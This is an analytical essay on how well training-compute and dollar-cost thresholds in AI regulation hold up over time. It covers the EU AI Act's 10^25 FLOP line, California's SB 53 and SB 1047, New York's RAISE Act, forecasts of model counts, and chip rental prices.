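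When a different company modifies a model, it normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A model can therefore cross the 10^25 threshold without anyone having to give notice. For example, a company might take an open-weight model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and train it further with 2 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25. The addition is less than a third of the original, so the guidelines would not normally treat the company as the developer of a new model, and the original developer's total is still 9 × 10^24.

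### Exceptions in both directions

A developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission measures these against the most advanced models of the day, so the bar rises as models improve. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to build something no better than GPT-4 would have a good case today. It would have to prove this with benchmark results and technical details, and its duties would continue while the Commission decided. It could not argue instead that its safeguards make the model safe.

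The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act and reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the training compute. A designated developer takes on the extra duties only when the Commission informs it of the designation, whereas a developer above the threshold has them as soon as its model qualifies. If the developer has already published the model's parameters, designation comes too late to affect that choice.

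The European Commission's *General FAQ* says of the 10^25 FLOP threshold that the Commission "must adjust this threshold when necessary to account for technological developments". Under the Act, an adjustment is necessary when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art, but this test does not settle whether to lower the threshold for better algorithms or raise it for larger training budgets.

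The Commission has already changed a related threshold. Its guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, a status that brings lighter duties such as documentation. The Commission revised that figure after a public consultation, having decided that small academic research models were poor examples of what the Act should cover. This was easier than changing 10^25 because the lower figure appears only in the guidelines.

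### The rules that use 10^26 now

The American threshold survives in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some of the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to companies that also have over $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26.

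California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and its first recommendation is due by 1 January 2027. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP each, so they fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The company would still have to publish its framework if even one of its models were above the threshold.

### How many models are above the lines?

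Epoch AI's later estimates show that four models had reached 10^25 FLOP when the EU's negotiators reached their agreement: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Ultra and, barely, Inflection-2. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33, plus 22 others that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out being above it. The list includes Saudi Aramco's Metabrain and Huawei's Pangu Ultra, which few people would have placed among the most advanced models then.

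Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They started with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1× a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. If the count grows at a steady rate from about 30 in April 2025 to their median, it is around 60 now.

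Not all of these models fall under the AI Act. Some are available only outside Europe, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast uses a database of notable models, so it misses obscure ones, and it leaves out companies that modify other developers' models.

The supply of chips helps explain the growth. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. At top speed, these would perform 10^25 FLOP in under two hours. In practice it would take longer, because OpenAI uses about half of its compute to serve customers and chips don't sustain top speed. Even so, a training run that was exceptional in 2023 now uses a small fraction of a large company's yearly capacity.

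The forecasts for 10^26 FLOP look too high so far. Kumar and Manning expected 45 to 148 models above that threshold by the end of 2028. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Epoch AI's published estimates place only a handful of models above 10^26: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4. The largest training run it knows of is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

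Secrecy explains some of the shortfall, since companies now reveal little about their biggest runs. Outside estimates have also changed. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 threshold, but its later estimate was 3.8 × 10^26. Still, Anthropic's disclosure suggests that many strong models did stay below the threshold, because companies found ways to improve them using less compute.

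### Capable models below 10^25

GPT-4 scores 126.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The models in this table all score higher, and all have estimated training compute below the EU's threshold.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Probably below 10^25 | 136.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 129.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
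| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 131.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | About 3 × 10^24 | 140.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 144 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

OpenAI has not published o1-mini's compute, and Epoch AI places it below 10^25 FLOP based only on the model's small size. The compute figure for Kimi K2 is based on its 32 billion active parameters and the 15.5 trillion training tokens that Moonshot reports, and its score is from Epoch AI's index. All the other models in the table have public parameters, because compute estimates for small closed models are rare. The table is therefore incomplete, and a closed model may have reached these scores earlier. On a single test, the GPQA Diamond science questions, DeepSeek-V2 beat GPT-4 earlier than the table shows, in May 2024, with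 about 10^24 FLOP.

Models trained with less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP had GPT-4's general ability by September 2024, eleven months before the EU's duties for developers began. If lawmakers wanted the threshold to cover models as capable as GPT-4, it was out of date before those duties took effect.

For the 10^26 threshold, a model below the line matched one above it within a week. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week after Grok 3, scored in the same band on the Intelligence Index with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI's heavy use of compute explains most of the difference in compute, but a regulator using the threshold would still have separated two models of similar ability.

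### Did the thresholds fail when the rates predicted?

The lifetime formula gives a date for each rate of progress once we know how far above the threshold the first model was. The table lists those dates for four models, using a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the last row and 10^25 in the others.

| First model | Compute ÷ threshold | At 3× a year | At 10× | At 60× | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
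| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 | November 2023 | July 2023 | May 2023 | September 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 2.7 | May 2025 | November 2024 | September 2024 | September 2024 (o1-mini) or December 2024 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 | April 2027 | June 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 (Kimi K2.5, 1.8 points short) |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 4.6 | July 2026 | October 2025 | July 2025 | February 2025 |

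Developers took longer to match GPT-4 below the 10^25 FLOP threshold than any of the rates predicted. Even at the slow rate of 3× a year, one could have done so before the negotiators had finished. Some of the difference may come from the estimate of GPT-4's compute. If GPT-4 took 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's interval, the slow rate gives July 2024, close to the actual date. Also, few developers outside OpenAI knew how to build such a model in 2023, and those that did were using their compute to train stronger ones. Anthropic's Claude 2 took 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP in July 2023 and scored 6.5 points lower than GPT-4.

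The next two rows show much faster catch-up. A match for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within three to six months, depending on whether o1-mini was below the threshold. That fits a rate of roughly 10× to 60× a year. Kimi K2.5 scored within 1.8 points of GPT-5 on almost exactly the date that 60× a year predicts. If a match requires scoring at least as high, the first candidate is Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, which would fit a rate between 10× and 20× a year, provided its training compute was also below 10^25 FLOP.

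Grok 3's row deserves little weight, because an inefficiently trained first model makes any threshold fail early. Without it, the 3× rate was too slow for both models from 2024 and later and too fast for GPT-4. A constant rate does not fit the EU threshold's short history, and the faster estimates fit the recent part better.

### Do the strongest models still cross the line first?

A good defence of 10^25 that does not depend on GPT-4's level of ability is that a threshold somewhat below the frontier should cover the strongest models when they first appear, even if it later misses models that match them with less compute. Developers who want the best possible model have usually used well over 10^25 FLOP to train it. No model in the table of capable models had the highest ECI score when it came out, except perhaps o1-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as the larger o1-preview. When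 GPT-5 took the lead, its training compute was 6.6 times the EU's threshold.

By the Act's own standard, then, the EU's threshold has aged mainly by covering too many models. Kimi K2.5 was about as good as the best model of five months earlier, and it is doubtful that this matches "the most advanced models". A regulator who accepts that definition has no strong reason to try to cover Kimi K2.5. Meanwhile, developers whose models are no longer remarkable are sending a growing number of notifications. The Commission will have to give the AI Office enough staff and money to do its work, according to the European Parliament's summary of the omnibus.

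The defence does not work for the 10^26 threshold. A rule at that level still covers the very largest runs, but it missed GPT-5, which was the strongest model in August 2025, and some of Anthropic's frontier models of 2026.

The threshold also doesn't help much against a danger that persists after better models exist. It only delays the danger, and for GPT-5's general ability the delay was about six to eight months.

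Six months gives the EU little time to lower its threshold. Under Article 97 of the Act, the Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three, so the objection period alone can take six months. Before that period began, the Commission would have to notice the problem and draft the measure. It would need to start almost as soon as the first model appeared. Designating individual models is quicker, but it depends on the Commission knowing what each model can do.

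Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. It would solve the workload problem, since they expect it to cover a stable 14 to 16 new models a year. But like the percentile threshold that Hooker suggested, it would rise as training runs grow, here by about 5× a year. If the compute needed for an ability fell by 10× a year, a run below this threshold could match a model trained at the frontier's scale after seven months, compared with twelve months if the threshold were fixed. With the largest known run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, which would exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet and narrowly include GPT-5.

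## Would a threshold set in dollars last longer than one set in FLOP?

A regulator could also set a threshold by what the training compute cost, for example $100 million. Such a threshold would usually stop covering a given capability sooner than a FLOP threshold, because the cost of the capability falls for two reasons. Better methods cut the FLOP needed by a factor of r each year, and cheaper chips cut the price of each FLOP by a second factor, h. The cost therefore falls by r × h a year, and the lifetime formula becomes

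lifetime in years = ln m ÷ ln(r × h)

where m is the first model's training cost divided by the threshold.

Byrnes breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, which was 2.5× a year. Savings in FLOP contributed 1.7× a year, cheaper hardware 1.3×, and code that makes better use of the chips most of the remaining 1.1×. Only the savings in FLOP reduce the coverage of a FLOP threshold, while all three reduce the coverage of a dollar threshold.

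### How fast is computation getting cheaper?

Epoch AI estimates h by dividing the combined top speed of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year after adjusting for inflation (90% interval 36% to 66%), or 45% without the adjustment. This is close to the older trend for machine-learning GPUs, whose performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years according to Epoch AI, or grew 1.4× a year.

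Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The table shows how many months it takes for the cost of a capability to fall tenfold.

| Yearly fall in the price of a FLOP (h) | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the same as a FLOP threshold) | 25.2 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| 1.06× (chip purchases, 2023 to mid-2024) | 23.9 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
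| 1.4× (long-run trend) | 19.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 |
| 2× (chip purchases, mid-2024 to 2025) | 15.4 | 9.2 | 5.8 |

Cheaper chips shorten the lifetime of a dollar threshold most when algorithmic progress is slow. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, they shorten the lifetime of a tenfold margin by about six months, compared with about two weeks if it is 60× a year.

With h at 1.4, rates of 3× and 10× imply that training costs fall by 4.2× to 14× a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found a similar fall in the price customers pay to run a model at a given benchmark score, about 5× to 10× a year. This is only a loose check, since the price of an answer also depends on profit margins and model size.

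### Did the 2026 shortages change the trend?

Epoch AI's purchase data stop at the end of 2025, before the worst of the chip and memory shortages. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of renting an Nvidia H100 under a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand from coding agents and open-weight models had risen sharply, and memory contract prices were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, so some cloud companies delayed or dropped new clusters. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

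Rents had risen further by mid-October. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for an index of actual transactions. The two indices may cover different kinds of contract, but they suggest that H100 rents rose by about 60% in a year, which makes h roughly 0.6. If rents kept rising at that rate, the cost would take 45 months to fall tenfold with r at 3 and 15 months with r at 10, so a dollar threshold would outlast a FLOP threshold.

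Such a rise probably can't continue for long, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar of purchase price as the H100. But prices are also rising. Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by 2026, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia has told large customers to expect server prices to rise by over 15% in early 2027. A 15% increase would cancel four or five months of improvement in performance per dollar at the 2023–2025 rate.

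### What does a run of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP cost?

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed, the middle of the typical range for training, performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^26 takes 70 million. The table shows what these runs cost at several hourly prices. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that rents during the 2023 boom started at about $4.70 an hour and went above $8.

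| Basis | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | FLOP that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented, 2023, $4.70 an hour | $33 million | $330 million | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Rented, 2023 peak, $8 an hour | $56 million | $560 million | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Rented, October 2025, $1.70 an hour | $12 million | $120 million | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| Rented, October 2026, $2.74 an hour | $19 million | $190 million | 5.2 × 10^25 |
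| Owned, 2023 chip price | $7 million | $74 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Owned, 2025 chip price | $6 million | $64 million | 1.6 × 10^26 |

The rows for owned chips spread the price of an H100, $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, over four years of constant use. They add 23% for networking, the allowance in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). They leave out the rest of the server, the building and the electricity, so owning costs more than these rows show, though probably still less than renting.

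No row includes staff, failed runs or experiments, which can cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. Renting the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run would cost less than 2% of that.

### California's $100 million test

California's SB 1047 combined a FLOP test with a dollar test. AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

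Supporters wanted the dollar test to protect small companies. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* argues that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have had few or no new duties, because few developers spend more than $100 million on a model.

The law covered only models that met both thresholds, so the dollar threshold could only reduce the number of models covered. At 2023 rental prices it excluded none, because any run of 10^26 FLOP cost well over $100 million. At October 2026 rental prices, such a run still costs nearly twice that. If rental prices started falling by 1.45× a year, the rate for chip purchases, the cost would drop below $100 million after 21 months, and the dollar threshold would then exempt some runs above 10^26 FLOP.

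The bill also let a state agency change the FLOP threshold from 2027, but not the dollar threshold, which would only rise with inflation, as Inside Global Tech explains. This would have made it hard for the agency to keep up with algorithmic progress. At October 2026 rents, $100 million buys 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the agency lowered the FLOP threshold to 10^25, models trained with between 10^25 and 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP would still be exempt, and only the legislature could change that.

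Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so no developer had to apply its training-cost test. California's later law, SB 53, kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the cost test.

### New York's test, signed and then repealed

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It counted only the final training run, not staff or failed runs, and priced the compute at average published US cloud rates when training began.

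The act also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. At October 2026 rents, $5 million buys about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of the main threshold. On paper, the act therefore covered one of the main ways developers reach frontier ability with little compute.

In practice, the distillation clause would have done little to close that route, because the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million on distilling a rival's frontier model would have had no duties, even though its own model counted as a frontier model. The clause would mostly have caught the smaller models of companies that the act already covered.

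Hochul and legislative leaders agreed at the signing to replace the dollar tests (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The amendment (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) repeals the original article and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It keeps the 10^26 threshold, now including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the cost test and the distillation clause are gone. It also describes a $5 million minimum for a large developer's single model, but the signed text uses that sum only for distilled models.

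The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after signing, and Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March. So New York's dollar test may have been in force for about a week.

### Are dollars or FLOP the better unit?

The best argument for a dollar threshold is that cost determines who can train a model. A few dozen companies and governments can afford a capability that costs $200 million, and many more can afford one that costs $200,000. FLOP alone isn't enough to work out who can afford a training run, because renting the compute for 10^25 FLOP cost $33 million in 2023 and $12 million in October 2025.

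A dollar threshold also covers fewer ordinary models as chips improve. A threshold of $33 million would have matched 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and 2.8 × 10^25 in October 2025, before the shortage brought it back to 1.7 × 10^25 a year later. The upward drift would help a regulator worried about the growing number of notifications, but it would slow that growth, not stop it, because companies also spend more each year. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that, at cloud rental prices, the cost of training the largest models has grown 2.5× a year since 2016.

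The drift makes coverage loss worse. In the earlier example, a FLOP threshold starts level with the largest training run, and a capability that appears two years later is 25 times above it. The threshold covers that capability for 35 months if r is 3 and 17 months if r is 10. With h at 1.4, the capability would be only 13 times above a dollar threshold that started at the same level, which would cover it for 21 months if r is 3 and 12 months if r is 10.

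Dollar costs are also harder to determine, because the price of computation varies by provider. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found that renting an H100 cost between $1.38 and $12.29 an hour in July. At those prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs between $97 million and $860 million, so a developer using the cheapest provider could argue that its run was below a $100 million threshold.

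Using an average price would remove some of this uncertainty, but lawmakers would have to choose which average. RAISE used published prices, and in October 2026 the median advertised H100 rate was $3.53, 29% above the rate in the transaction index. SemiAnalysis points out that customers negotiate most rental contracts privately and that posted prices often lag contract prices. Lawmakers would also need to specify which chip's price to use, since a newer chip can do the same work for much less.

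Using actual spending instead would favour companies that make their own chips. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the companies pay to have them made, which puts Google's TPU v6e at almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100. Google would appear to spend far less on training a model than a rival that trained an identical one on rented Nvidia chips.

Coverage also depends on when training starts. A developer running its H100s at half their top speed would have paid $96 million for 10^26 FLOP at October 2025 rents and $132 million at March 2026 rents. Under either state's test, the same model would have been exempt if training began in October and covered if it began in March.

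Inflation and exchange rates cause smaller problems. Raising a threshold with inflation, as SB 1047 would have done, shortens the time a tenfold margin lasts by less than two weeks, even if algorithms become 3× more efficient each year. The RAISE Act specified US prices, so exchange rates would not have affected its test. SB 1047 did not say which country's prices to use. Exchange rates would matter for a threshold in euros, because cloud companies and chip makers mostly set prices in dollars.

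Developers can count FLOP from their own training logs, and the total doesn't change with market prices. A dollar threshold needs the same record of chips and hours, plus a price that the developer and the regulator can dispute, so FLOP is the better unit for a threshold that has to last. Cost is more useful for estimating how many people could train a dangerous model, which could help a regulator decide how low to set the FLOP threshold.

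### Revenue tests

The dollar thresholds that remain in state law are based on a company's revenue rather than the cost of a model. California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act place their heavier duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A 2026 draft bill in the US House of Representatives, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same figure to define large frontier developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

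Better algorithms and cheaper chips don't weaken a revenue test, because a company's revenue doesn't shrink when its models take less compute to train. But in California and New York the test applies only to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A company with billions in revenue whose models all stay below that threshold has no duties under either law, so both laws still lose coverage as training becomes more efficient.

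A revenue test also misses some developers with very capable models. A new company can raise billions from investors and train a model above 10^26 FLOP before it earns $500 million a year. It would still have to publish basic information about the model and report serious safety incidents in New York, but it would not have to publish a safety framework. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are, though the test makes sense as a way to spare companies that can't afford the paperwork.
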